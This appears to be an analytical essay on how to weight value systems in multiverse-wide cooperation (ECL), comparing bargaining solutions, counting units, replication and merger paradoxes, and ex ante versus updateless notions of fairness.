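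The solution thus combines an egalitarian principle with a utilitarian one. The prior enters only through the utilitarian sum, and de Clippel attributes the violation of probability invariance to that sum. Someone who favours prior weights because they seem fair therefore assumes that fairness includes maximising an expected total. Many utilitarians would agree, but people who understand fairness as a limit on maximising totals would not.

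### What real offers lead to

The two solutions can give different results even in small cases. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2022), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts under Incomplete Information*, study how two parties would bargain if their private information becomes public in time for the contract's payments to depend on it. Their 2019 working paper includes an example in which a laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier negotiate over future profits. The supplier knows whether its chip will be old or new, the manufacturer knows whether its other components will be old or new, and each considers the other's two types equally likely. The manufacturer is risk-neutral, while the supplier is risk-averse and values a payment of *x* at √*x*. The table gives the total profit and the payments to the supplier, in millions of dollars.

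| Components and chip | Total profit | Ordinary Nash solution for each case | Harsanyi–Selten | Myerson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old components, old chip | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Old components, new chip | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| New components, old chip | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| New components, new chip | 15 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Applying the ordinary Nash solution to each case separately is wasteful because it exposes the supplier to risk by making its payment depend on the manufacturer's components. The manufacturer doesn't mind risk and could bear it at no cost to itself. Both other solutions remove the supplier's risk.

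The two solutions differ in whether the supplier's payment depends on its own chip. Myerson's solution gives the supplier a third of the average profit with its chip, which is 3.5 million of 10.5 million for an old chip and 4.5 million of 13.5 million for a new one. The Harsanyi–Selten solution gives it 4 million with either chip, a third of the overall average of 12 million. An ordinary Nash bargain would give the supplier the same amount if it negotiated before knowing which chip it would have. The Harsanyi–Selten payments therefore insure the supplier against having the worse chip, even though it already knows which chip it has. Under either solution, the manufacturer expects 8 million whatever its components.

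De Clippel and colleagues then ask which contract the parties would reach in a simple game. First, each proposes a contract. Then each privately decides whether to be conciliatory or to insist on its own proposal. If both are conciliatory, they get one of the two contracts at random. If only one insists, they will probably agree on its terms, but the talks may fail. If both insist, the talks fail. De Clippel and colleagues study what happens to the equilibria in which both parties are conciliatory as the risk of failure when only one insists shrinks towards zero.

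In the limit, every contract that is efficient at the interim stage is a Myerson solution, in the version that *Two-person bargaining with verifiable information* (de Clippel and Minelli, 2002) adapted to verifiable types. The result requires the sets of possible utilities to have smooth edges, and a mild condition, which the chip example meets, ensuring that every type strictly gains. A further assumption, that nobody's behaviour reveals anything they don't know themselves, guarantees that the limit is efficient. Under these conditions the Harsanyi–Selten contract is ruled out unless it coincides with Myerson's. The same conclusion holds for several other procedures, including one where offers sometimes get lost and one where each side waits for the other to concede.

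This may not matter to agents who never make offers. The parties in the game will be conciliatory only if no type would do better by insisting, and a supplier that already knows it has a new chip can insist on being paid for it. A civilisation in another universe can't make demands, nor can it make its behaviour depend on the types of others, as the chip contract does, because it will never observe them.

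The result is relevant to ECL only if agents coordinate on what they would have agreed to had they been able to negotiate, and in that case it counts against prior weights. Like the supplier, a civilisation deliberating about ECL already knows its own type, so hypothetical negotiators in its position would not settle for the ex ante terms. If the agents are looking for the fairest compromise, a prediction about hard bargaining is of little use to them. De Clippel thinks that arguments of this kind make sense for bargaining but are less compelling in social choice.

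Even on the first reading, the result does not give the agents an alternative. Myerson's solution is for two players. To get exponents for art and knowledge from it, one would first have to extend it to many universes, which raises the same difficulties as extending Harsanyi and Selten's. But the result does rule out one defence of prior weights, that they are simply what bargaining with private information leads to.

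### Credences as exponents

Philosophers have also used these weights to work out how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true, another problem in which nobody negotiates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a bargain and use the person's credence (degree of belief) in each theory as its exponent in the Nash product.

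Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that this makes the solution independent of clones. It makes no difference whether someone has a credence of 0.6 in one theory or 0.3 in each of two identical copies of it. This is the splitting property again, and it counts somewhat in the solution's favour because a well-known rival, the rule of following whichever theory you find most credible, lacks it. Under that rule, someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two theories follows the first, but if they divide it into two versions with 0.3 each, they follow the second instead.

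In the simplest case, there are two options, each the favourite of one theory, and the disagreement point gives both theories their worst result. The Nash solution is then a lottery that gives each theory's favourite a chance equal to the credence in that theory. Art likewise got 75 per cent of resources under prior exponents when nobody would produce anything without a compromise.

Moral theories have no obvious disagreement point, however, since there is no fact about what would happen if bargaining between them failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the expected result of a lottery that picks one theory to determine the choice, with each theory's probability equal to one's credence in it. Using this disagreement point with credences as exponents would count the credences twice, just as numbers count twice in Treutlein's example. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt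 tentatively conclude that the bargaining approach is worse than at least one version of the leading alternative, maximising the expected value of one's choice across theories.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, bring in credences at a different point. They begin with the intuition that a donor who is 75 per cent confident in a theory should spend 75 per cent of the money as it recommends. Followed literally, this can waste money. Suppose a donor is torn equally between a theory on which more births are good and one on which they are bad. Half of the money goes to a fertility programme and half to contraception, and the two cancel out, although spending all of it on malaria nets would be better on both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore imagine a representative of each theory who controls a share of the money, determined by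 the donor's credence in that theory, and can make deals with the others. In the art and knowledge example, the types' numbers already determine each type's starting position through the disagreement point.

The comparison supports part of the formal case for prior weights. It shows that exponents can be meaningful where bargaining power is not, and that it is reasonable to want a compromise that does not depend on how finely the parties are divided. It is much weaker evidence about fairness between populations. At most one of the rival moral theories is true, and if a theory with a credence of 1/4 is false, giving it a small exponent wrongs nobody. The possible types of Harsanyi and Selten's buyer are similar, since only one of them is the buyer's actual type. The 250 civilisations that value knowledge, however, exist alongside the 750 that value art, and the smaller exponent leaves them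 worse off.

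## What is counted: value systems, universes or individual copies

In the art and knowledge example, every universe holds one civilisation that acts as a single agent, so it makes no difference whether we count universes or agents. In other cases the counts differ. Suppose there are eleven universes. Type A has 1,000 agents in one of them, and type B has one agent in each of the other ten. The ratio of A to B is 1 to 1 if we count value systems, 1 to 10 if we count universes, and 100 to 1 if we count agents.

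Setting exponents equal to prior probabilities does not settle which of these ratios to use, because the prior probability of type A could be either of two figures. The probability that a random universe has type A is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, while the probability that a random agent has type A is 1,000/1,010, or about 99 per cent. Treutlein's p(t) is the chance that a given player has type t, but the model has exactly one player per universe, so this definition does not distinguish between the two.

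The table shows what share of all resources goes to A's goal under each count. Each universe has one unit of resources, however many agents live there, and returns diminish as in the earlier example.

| Unit | Ratio of A to B | Share for A's goal if nobody produces anything without a compromise | Share for A's goal if each type would otherwise pursue its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value systems | 1 to 1 | 50% | 7.5% |
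| Universes | 1 to 10 | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Agents | 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 17.1% |

With nothing to fall back on, B is almost at the mercy of the count. In the last column its ten universes protect it. A could get at most 17.4 per cent there without pushing B below its disagreement point, and counting agents gives A nearly all of that. (A gains even when only 2.1 per cent goes to its goal, because a little spending in every universe escapes the diminishing returns of spending everything in one.)

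### A payoff that nobody has to divide

Large groups usually have a claim to more because their members must divide what the group receives. A village of 1,000 needs a hundred times as much grain as a village of ten to feed everyone equally well. The members of a type share one payoff without having to divide it, so this reason for counting agents does not apply to them.

Someone who still wants to count agents could argue that people benefit when the world goes as they wish, even in places they will never see. If A's goal is art and B's is knowledge, more art benefits A's 1,000 agents and more knowledge benefits B's ten. But this is an argument for adding up benefits, with utility coefficients of 100 to 1, and it requires a common unit for the two goals. In the example, maximising that sum would put 99.99 per cent of resources into art, and B would do far better by refusing the deal.

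Art lovers need not see their goal this way. People who want art in every universe usually think that art itself matters, not that it matters to satisfy art lovers. On their view, the number of people who hold a value adds nothing to the case for it, so it is natural to count value systems. But it is hard to say where one value system ends and another begins. Suppose half of A's agents come to prefer sculpture very slightly to painting. Strictly speaking, A has become two value systems, which together hold two thirds of the total exponent instead of A's original half, although almost every outcome suits both equally well. Avoiding this jump would require a measure of how similar two value systems are, which the bargaining model lacks.

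Universes are the hardest unit to defend on principle. B's ten regions count as ten universes only because they cannot affect each other. If they could exchange signals, they would form one universe and the ratio would be 1 to 1, even though the agents, goals and resources would be the same. A defender can reply that the number of universes is a proxy for the resources each type brings to the compromise, but then resources should set the weight.

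### Copies at the bargaining table

Kalai (1977) proved in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* that the weighted Nash solutions for two people are exactly those that arise from the symmetric Nash solution when each person appears several times.

The weights follow as they did when every universe had its own seat. If player 1 appears *m* times and player 2 appears *k* times, and every copy receives whatever the original would have received, the symmetric solution maximises

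$$(x_1-d_1)^m\,(x_2-d_2)^k.$$

The exponents, scaled to sum to 1, are *m*/(*m* + *k*) and *k*/(*m* + *k*). If two people divide one unit and get nothing without a deal, player 1 gets the *x* that maximises *m* ln *x* + *k* ln(1 − *x*). Setting the derivative to zero gives *x* = *m*/(*m* + *k*). Player 1 therefore gets half when each player has one copy, and two thirds when player 1 has two copies and player 2 has one.

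*2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) calls the number of copies behind a player's weight "clout". This interpretation of the exponents doesn't involve patience or the chance to make proposals, so it suits parties that never meet. The theorem converts a count into exponents, but it applies equally well to counts of agents, value systems or universes, so it doesn't determine which to count.

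The result also depends on the Nash solution. Kalai observed that under Nash's rule, a player can often gain by pretending to be two people. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could get, seemed immune to this. Thomson's *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) shows that the immunity depends on how replication is defined. In Kalai's definition, as in the derivation above, the copies do not compete with each other. Thomson considers it more natural to let the copies divide the original player's share in any way they like, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is then no longer immune.

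Dividing one unit between two players shows the difference. Suppose player 1 becomes two agents. If both enjoy the whole of player 1's share *x*, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets *x* = 1 − *x*, or one half, because each participant could get at most the whole unit. If the two agents must split the share, three agents compete for the unit and each gets a third.

| Solution | Player 1's share if the two agents enjoy it jointly | Player 1's share if they divide it |
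|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Nash's solution gives two thirds either way, because two agents who divide *x* equally contribute (*x*/2)² to the product, and the product is largest at the same *x* as it would be with *x*². *Replication invariance on non-transferable utility games* (2000) calls the two concepts conflictual and non-conflictual replication, and extends them to games in which smaller groups can also make their own deals.

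Agents of one type share a payoff without dividing it, so they belong in the first column. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore gives A the same outcome whether it has one agent or 1,000. If the disagreement point is each type pursuing its own goal, about 8 per cent of resources go to A's goal, whichever unit we count. Treutlein's objection to this solution in the three-player example depends on the assumption that agents who share a payoff should count separately. Those who would rather not choose a unit can keep the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but they must give up Nash's condition that removing unchosen options doesn't change the outcome.

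### Losing weight by joining forces

Merger, the opposite of replication, leads to a puzzle that John Harsanyi described in 1977. When three people divide one unit, each can expect a third. But if two of them agree to bargain as a single party, each party gets half, so the allies end up with a quarter each and are worse off than if they had bargained separately. Economists call this the Harsanyi paradox or the joint-bargaining paradox.

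Chae and Heidhues proposed a solution with this feature in 2004. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, express it as a Nash product in which the exponent on each member's gain is one divided by the size of the member's group, so every group has the same total exponent. One of Chae and Heidhues's axioms is that a group whose members are interchangeable can send a single delegate, and each member must get what the delegate would have got. Applying the solution to types amounts to counting value systems. Each A agent has a hundredth of the exponent of a B agent, because it shares its group's total exponent with 999 others.

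Merging hurts the two allies even if they want the same thing and can enjoy it jointly without dividing the winnings. They get two thirds with a seat each and half with a shared seat. However, agents of the same type never decide to merge, and they could not stay apart if merging hurt them. For them, the paradox tests intuitions about whether it is fair for two parties to have less say because they happen to agree.

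Chae and Heidhues attribute the paradox to the allies giving up two "rights to talk" for one. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, builds this idea into a bargaining procedure. Each group first agrees on a proposal, and one group's proposal is then chosen at random for everyone else to accept or reject. Members lose influence by joining a larger group if every group has the same chance of being chosen, but keep it if a group's chance is proportional to its size.

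Vidal-Puga tests the change on an example in which players 1 and 2 can each produce 1 alone but only 2 together, because they have different information. Player 3 can produce about 2.69 alone, and all three together can produce about 5.19, so a deal between the pair and player 3 adds 0.5. Players 1 and 2 can expect about 1.135 each if they bargain separately. If they bargain as one party, they receive 1.125 each when the pair gets half of the added 0.5, and about 1.167 each when it gets two thirds because they are two of the three players. In a 2012 version of the paper, Vidal-Puga proves that weights proportional to size remove the paradox in convex games, where a newcomer adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one within it.

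Removing the paradox is a good reason for proportional weights where people choose whether to join, but it does not make them the only reasonable rule. In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) use axioms about consistency, invariance and monotonicity to derive a family of solutions in which the bargaining power of a group with *c* members is proportional to *c*^α, for some constant α ≥ 0. With α = 0, every group has equal power, and with α = 1, power is proportional to group size. With α = 1/2, the 1,000 A agents would have ten times the power of the ten B agents. The splitting axiom would require α = 1, the only value at which two halves of a group together have the power of the whole, but Chae and Moulin take the groups as given.

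Strategic bargaining does not always favour larger groups either. Sethi and Yoo's *Group bargaining* models two groups that divide a fixed surplus and must each ratify the result by a vote. A group's total share does not depend on its size, but it rises with the majority the group requires for ratification, because a larger required majority makes the group harder to satisfy.

The most sympathetic case for weighting by size is that players may represent constituencies of different sizes. In *On weighted Shapley values*, Kalai and Samet (1987) show that unequal weights can arise naturally in this situation. The Shapley value gives each player the average of what it adds when players arrive one at a time in random order. Suppose A and B are constituencies of 1,000 and 10 members, each member arrives separately, and a surplus appears only once all 1,010 are present. Every member is equally likely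 to arrive last, so the last arrival belongs to A with probability 1,000/1,010, and A gets about 99 per cent of the surplus.

Laruelle and Valenciano (2008) address the same concern with size in *Bargaining in Committees of Representatives*, where they ask which voting rule suits a committee whose members act for groups of different sizes. In a parliament or a trade union, though, each constituent has a separate stake, such as a wage or a tax bill, and a bad deal costs a large constituency more in total. The calculation with A and B gives the same answer whether the members have separate stakes or one shared goal, but there is an obvious reason for the larger side to get more only when the stakes are separate.

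### Buying weight with copies

If weight follows the number of agents, a type can gain weight by making more of them. B could draw level with A if each of its ten agents made 99 copies of itself. The exponents would change from 100 to 1 to an even split, although B would have no new goal and nothing more to offer. (Whether identical copies have any separate value is a further dispute.)

Vidal-Puga's rule has this weakness even in a small game. Two players can produce one unit together and nothing apart, so each gets half. A third player, who contributes nothing, then joins player 2. Because the rule weights a group by its size, the pair now gets two thirds and player 1 gets one third. Vidal-Puga defends this result by arguing that a player with nothing to contribute may still have bargaining power. That is possible in a negotiation, since the newcomer can make proposals, but among universes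 that never negotiate, such a newcomer only adds to the count.

Making copies also uses resources. In a simple model, two types share a surplus of 1 in proportion to their copies, and both get the same number of copies per unit of resources. If type 1 spends *a* and type 2 spends *b*, type 1 is left with *a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*. Taking *b* as given, type 1 does best by choosing *a* so that *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. When both types do this, each spends 1/4. They split the surplus equally, as they would have without the extra copies, but waste half of it on making them.

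Participants in ECL should not assume that the other side's copying is independent of their own. If type 1's decision to make copies is evidence that type 2 will do the same, type 1 can expect to use resources on copies without gaining weight, so it has reason to hold back. This reason depends on symmetry between the types, because a type that can make each copy with a thousandth of the resources others need gains weight even if every type makes copies.

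Voting theory has a related safeguard. Nicolaus Tideman, in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987), calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Under his criterion, adding a clone should not change whether someone from the group wins, but many voting rules fail this test. Suppose three voters prefer Ann to Bob, two prefer Bob to Ann, and candidates earn a point each time a voter ranks a rival below them. Ann wins by 3 points to 2. Then Bill enters, and everyone ranks him just below Bob. Bob now beats Ann by 7 points to 6, although no voter has changed their mind about the two of them.

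Tideman's condition, independence of clones, concerns adding candidates, whereas adding hundreds of voters can reasonably change an election's result. A type resembles a candidate because the compromise can favour its goal, but it also resembles a bloc of voters because its members may have claims. Listing one type under two names is like entering Bill as a candidate, and prior exponents satisfy the condition in that case because the two names share a fixed total. Creating 990 new B agents is like adding voters, which the condition does not cover.

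Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that digital minds could multiply much faster than people, so one vote per mind could give power to whoever makes the most copies. A society could restrict copying or make all copies share the original's vote. No one can enforce a limit on copying across separate universes, but the agents could adopt the sharing rule in their own calculations. A's 1,000 agents would then have one claim if they all descend from a single agent, and 1,000 if they arose independently. Lineages would become a fourth unit to count, and distant agents would have to estimate A's history as well as its numbers.

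### Can a prior be manipulated?

A defender of prior weights can answer that the prior is settled before anyone acts, so nobody can change it by making copies. This is correct in Treutlein's model, where the number of universes does not depend on what anyone does and each universe has one player. A civilisation that fills its universe with copies of itself still occupies one universe. This resistance to copying is probably the best argument for counting universes, and it partly makes up for the arbitrariness of that unit.

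The answer fails if the prior reflects what agents are expected to do. Suppose we count agents, and each universe starts with one agent, who is equally likely to be of either type. Type 1 agents reliably make nine copies of themselves, and type 2 agents make none. Anyone who knows this will expect ten out of every eleven agents to be of type 1. They will therefore set type 1's exponent at 10/11 before any copies exist, so type 1 gains weight from copying without changing the prior afterwards. If nobody would produce anything without a compromise, art then gets 91 per cent of resources instead of 50.

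A causal decision theorist would still see no incentive to make copies, because copying in one universe does not affect the weights that agents elsewhere assign. But ECL relies on evidential reasoning. A type 1 agent that decides to copy itself gains evidence that agents like it do the same, and that distant agents who understand type 1 have accounted for this in their weights. The same evidential reasoning that gives the agent a reason to cooperate therefore also gives it a reason to copy itself, unless it expects other types to copy themselves as much.

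Counting universes leaves a smaller loophole. If the expansion of space continues to accelerate, distant galaxies will eventually lose contact with one another. A civilisation that settles many of them before then will end up in many regions that cannot affect each other, turning one universe into many. A prior that predicts this rewards expansion, just as the other prior rewards copying.

The agents could close both loopholes by using a prior that describes only how types arise and ignores what they do afterwards. Without a common clock, they would have to agree on where to draw that line, perhaps at some stage of a civilisation's development. They would also lose the part of the original argument that ties weight to the number of universes a type can expect to occupy, because a type that went on to occupy a thousand universes would have the same weight as one that arose equally often and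 stayed where it was.

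## Fairness before and after types are known

Treutlein's fairness argument judges a compromise *ex ante*. We can also judge it at the interim stage or *ex post*, when everyone knows all the types. A compromise can look fair at one of these stages and unfair at another.

The economist Peter Diamond published the classic illustration in 1967. In a common version, Ann and Bob have equal claims to a good that they cannot divide. We can give it to Ann or toss a coin for it. Either way, one of them gets the good and the other gets nothing, so the two options are equally unequal ex post. They differ ex ante because the toss gives Bob a chance, which Diamond thought made it the better option.

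### Two meanings of "ex ante"

Before the toss, Ann and Bob know who they are, and the only thing they don't know is how the coin will land. The agents in Treutlein's argument are supposed not to know who they are. These two kinds of ignorance are easy to confuse, but they support different conclusions.

Diamond's kind of fairness supports weight in proportion to numbers when claims are equal. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 universes hold art lovers, and we draw one universe at random to decide what everyone pursues. Every universe has the same chance of being drawn, and art is chosen with probability 3/4. But the universes' types are already settled when the lottery is held, so the weights come from the actual numbers. The prior matters only as an estimate of those numbers, though a very good one when types are independent. When universes tend to resemble one another, an agent's own type is further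 evidence about the numbers, and someone who wants the best estimate has no reason to ignore it.

Before the agents know their types, giving every universe equal chances doesn't determine which compromise is fair. Treutlein's prior treats all universes alike, so each is 3/4 likely to hold art lovers and 1/4 likely to hold knowledge lovers. Any compromise that depends only on types therefore gives every universe the same lottery, whether it uses prior exponents, uses equal exponents, or gives art lovers the whole benefit. Choosing between these rules requires a view about which lottery is best for someone who could turn out to be either type.

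### Harsanyi's chooser

John Harsanyi supplied such a view in the 1950s. A person picks the arrangements for a society while supposing that they have an equal chance of being each of its members. A rational person in this position, Harsanyi argued, maximises expected utility, which here is the average utility of the members. If we group the members by type, the chooser has probability p(t) of being type t and maximises

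$$\sum_t p(t)\,u_t.$$

In this sum, the priors are coefficients on the utilities. In the art and knowledge example, their 3 to 1 ratio gives art 90 per cent of resources, compared with 85 per cent when the priors are exponents. Adding the utilities also requires a common unit for the two goals. Harsanyi believed that people can compare utilities by imagining themselves with someone else's circumstances and tastes. This is hard even between neighbours, and harder between civilisations whose goals have nothing to do with how anyone's life goes.

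Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, separates two decisions behind the coefficients: how likely the chooser is to be each person, and how to scale each person's utility. The chooser multiplies the two numbers, so they look like a single weight. Garrabrant thinks the first decision is closer to an empirical question, although an equal chance of being everyone makes little sense when some people may never exist. Garrabrant knows of no independent answer for the scaling.

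### The logarithmic reading

Prior exponents correspond to a chooser with a different aim. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the weighted Nash solution with exponents p(t) maximises

$$\sum_t p(t)\,\ln(x_t-d_t),$$

which is the expected logarithm of the chooser's gain over the disagreement point.

Suppose the chooser is equally likely to be either of two types. One option gives the types gains of 4 and 1, and another gives each a gain of 2. The expected gain is 2.5 under the first option and 2 under the second, but the expected logarithm of the gain is the same under both, because 4 × 1 = 2 × 2. A chooser who maximizes the expected logarithm is therefore indifferent between them. This chooser doesn't need a common unit for the two types' utilities, because rescaling one type's utility adds the same constant to every option's expected logarithm.

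The logarithm also yields Diamond's verdict. Suppose the good is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Harsanyi's chooser, who is equally likely to be Ann or Bob, is indifferent between giving Ann the good and tossing a coin for it, because both have an expected utility of 1/2. The logarithmic chooser strongly prefers the toss, because giving Ann the good leaves Bob with a gain of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

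This result depends on the chooser in Garrabrant's version first averaging over randomness in the world, then taking the logarithm, and then averaging over who they might be. In the ECL model, randomness in the world is hard to separate from uncertainty about who one is, because which type a universe holds is a fact about the world that also determines who one is. Harsanyi could also object that the utilities already reflect each type's attitude to risk. Taking logarithms adds further caution about turning out to be the wrong type, and ignorance alone does not justify that caution.

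Garrabrant's case for the logarithm combines two ideals, maximising the average gain and maximising the minimum gain, which lead to the same choice once gains are suitably rescaled. The rescaling is the same as in de Clippel's result about the Harsanyi–Selten solution, and it gives each person a gain of exactly 1 at the outcome with the highest expected logarithm. The logarithm has a slope of 1 at a gain of 1, so for small changes the expected logarithm and the expected gain rise and fall together. No small change can raise the expected logarithm, so none can raise the expected gain. Since people can mix outcomes by lottery, no large change can raise the expected gain either. Lifting the worst-off person above 1 would raise the expected gain, so that is also impossible.

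This makes prior exponents an attractive compromise for people who can't compare utilities. However, the scale is derived from the answer, so it isn't independent evidence that the answer is fair. If people had a reliable common unit, the ex ante argument in Harsanyi's form would support coefficients equal to the priors. Garrabrant suggests that one might want Nash bargaining even then, for fairness, which would be a reason to limit ex ante recommendations.

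### Rawls's chooser

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls also has people choose principles without knowing their place in society, but he gives them no probabilities of occupying each place. He argues that they would then judge each arrangement by its worst position. He applies this test to goods such as income and opportunities rather than to utilities.

Prior weights cannot arise from this choice, because the people making it have no priors. In the art and knowledge example, a similar rule would maximise the smaller of the two types' gains, each measured as a share of the most that type could gain. That gives both types about 57 per cent, which is again the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The number of each type still affects the disagreement point but is given no further weight.

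A worst-case rule needs a common scale for utilities, just as a sum does, and the choice of scale can cause trouble for both. Garrabrant illustrates this with two characters from *Sesame Street*. Cookie Monster gets so much utility from each cookie that a sum directs nearly all resources to him. Oscar the Grouch hates everything and gets only a minute amount of utility from even the best world, so a rule that looks at the worst-off person directs nearly all resources to him instead.

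Rawls urged caution partly because the worst positions might be intolerable. That reason has little force here because no type ends up worse off than it would be without a compromise. Another of his reasons, the lack of probabilities, is more relevant. An agent that has seen only one universe has little evidence about how often art lovers arise in the others, and two careful agents could reach very different priors. Treutlein's model avoids this problem by assuming a common prior. Without that assumption, anyone using Harsanyi's or Garrabrant's chooser would have to specify whose probabilities it uses.

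### The remote-controlled cake maker

Even when everyone agrees on the probabilities, an arrangement they all accept ex ante may look bad to someone who has learned more. Oesterheld gives an example with two agents. Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite preference. On day one, they know that on day two each will receive two buttons that control a machine. The machine makes only one flavour of cake, and they don't yet know which. One button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20 per cent more cake to the other agent. Each agent can press only one button, they cannot communicate, and their reasoning is perfectly correlated.

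On day one the agents' situations are symmetrical, so it seems fair to maximise the sum of their utilities with equal coefficients. On day two they learn that the machine makes vanilla. A vanilla cake is worth twice as much to agent 2, so under the agreed sum agent 1 sends its cake away and agent 2 keeps its own. Agent 1 gets nothing, although it could have had some cake by ignoring the deal. According to Oesterheld, it now seems more natural to double the coefficient on agent 1's utility. A cake then adds the same amount to the weighted sum whichever agent receives it, so the 20 per cent bonus for sending makes it best for each agent to send its cake to the other.

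The table gives the results if the first button sends one cake and a cake of the less-liked flavour is worth 1. The values in the last column hold if both flavours are equally likely on day one.

| Rule | Agent who prefers the flavour made | Other agent | What each expects on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Coefficients reset on day two | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Equal coefficients kept from day one | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

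On day one both agents prefer to keep the equal coefficients, though each has a 50% chance of losing by it. Oesterheld concludes that they should commit in advance, and calls the resulting coefficients *updateless weights*. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best before it receives its evidence, and follows that policy whatever it learns.

If the agents apply the Nash solution on day two, with equal exponents and the first row as the disagreement point, it selects the second row instead of this bargain, because it never leaves anyone worse off than they would be without a deal. Treutlein's rule has the same property because it measures gains after agents have learned their type. It therefore gives up some of what a fully ex ante bargain could achieve, but no type regrets joining.

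Oesterheld doubts that the choice between early and late weights matters much in practice. To shift the weights considerably, an agent would need broad and reliable knowledge of the whole multiverse, including which decisions distant agents face and how those decisions affect each value system. Learning that the compromise harms one's values in one's own universe is not enough, because it may benefit them elsewhere. Treutlein assumes for similar reasons that new information about an agent's circumstances won't change the compromise, either because agents can bind themselves or because they never learn enough for it to matter. If a piece of information would shift the weights a lot, Oesterheld regards it as potentially harmful and thinks it important to persuade others to become updateless before they come across it.

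These doubts are reasonable for discoveries about physics or distant civilisations. They apply less well to an agent's own type, which every agent already knows and which can be strong evidence about the other universes. The cake lovers also already have their day-two preferences on day one, so each can see that the early deal serves its own goals, whereas there was never a time when an art-loving civilisation might still have turned out to love knowledge.

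### When the other type does not exist

The hardest case for the ex ante standpoint is when the types never coexist. Suppose a single fair coin decides whether every universe holds type 1 or every universe holds type 2, so each type has a prior of 1/2. Once agents know their own type, they also know how the coin landed, so each is certain that it has no bargaining partner.

In Treutlein's model, each type can then expect one unit of its own good per universe by ignoring the other, and no compromise would give it more. The exponents are still 1/2 each, but they have no effect.

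A calculation made before the toss gives a different answer. If each type would pursue only its own goal, the expected output per universe is half a unit of art and half a unit of knowledge. If whichever type comes to exist would divide its resources evenly, it is certain to produce 0.71 units of each, 41 per cent more than the expected amount under the first policy.

That is the same improvement as when the two types are equally common and independent, because ex ante the two cases have the same feasible set and the same disagreement point. If the coin instead favours type 1 with probability 3/4, the ex ante figures match those of the original art and knowledge example. A consistently ex ante version of Treutlein's rule would then require a multiverse of art lovers to spend 15 per cent of its resources on knowledge, even though nobody in it wants knowledge.

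The table shows how the two standpoints differ between these extremes. Both types have a prior of 1/2 in every row, and the rows vary in how much universes resemble one another. The last two columns give the change in a type's expected utility relative to no compromise, as judged by agents who know their own type.

| Probability each type gives to another player sharing its type | Best symmetrical compromise at the interim stage | Even split agreed ex ante |
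|---|---|---|
| 50% | +41% | +41% |
| 75% | +5% | −6% |
| 90% | +0.6% | −21% |
| 100% | 0% | −29% |

Before agents know their type, the even split is always the best symmetrical policy. Once they know it, the even split stops being worthwhile for those who assign their own type a probability above about 71 per cent.

### The updateless answer

An updateless agent might accept the loss in the last row. The usual argument starts from the counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after tails, when paying only loses $100. Similarly, art lovers who exist because a coin landed heads could spend resources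 on knowledge, since knowledge lovers would have spent resources on art had it landed tails.

There are two ways to fill in this argument. In the first, the agents keep their own values but don't update on the coin toss. An art lover chooses the policy that yields the most expected art across both results. That policy is the even split, provided that the art lover's choice is evidence of what the knowledge lovers would have done. This requires the art lover to care about worlds that might have existed but don't. In Treutlein's model, type 1 wants art in every universe that exists. If the coin landed heads, the tails world doesn't exist, so type 1 places no value on more art there.

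The other way is to be updateless about values too. The agent then acts as it would have wanted to before it had any particular goal, by maximising a sum over all the goals it might have had. It chooses as Harsanyi's chooser does, but counts merely possible types as well as actual ones. Correlation with the absent type no longer matters, but the agent again faces the problem of scale, and it is unclear where the list of possible goals ends. If the prior gives some chance to a type that values suffering, the agent would have to give that type a share even in a universe where no such agents exist.

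Part of the appeal of updatelessness comes from cases in which a choice affects whether the agent exists. Suppose a machine builds an agent only if it predicts that the agent will spend an hour repairing the machine. Agents who take their existence for granted see no reason to do the repairs, so the machine never builds them. This is a good reason for agents not to take their existence for granted when it partly depends on their choice. But an art lover's decision cannot alter the coin toss, so this reason does not apply to the art lover.

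Doubt about one's own position could provide another route to trade. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, considers agents whose choices someone predicts by simulation. Such an agent can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation, so it has to reason more impartially, as an updateless agent would. If knowledge lovers in the tails world might simulate art lovers to check whether they would keep the deal, an art lover can no longer be sure that the coin landed heads, and trade becomes possible again. This is ordinary trade under uncertainty, in which the seemingly absent type has a claim only to the extent that it may exist after all.

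### The reply of an agent that knows its values

Armstrong's objection to deals that agents could only have made before they existed applies here. An agent that foresees a counterfactual mugging can gain by committing itself to pay, but an art lover has no earlier self that could have gained by committing to help knowledge lovers, since it can only lose by the deal from the first moment it exists. Armstrong also holds that agents have no responsibility to promote something else they would have maximised had things gone differently. Armstrong warns that without this assumption, acausal trade could become the maximisation of one universal utility function based on the prior.

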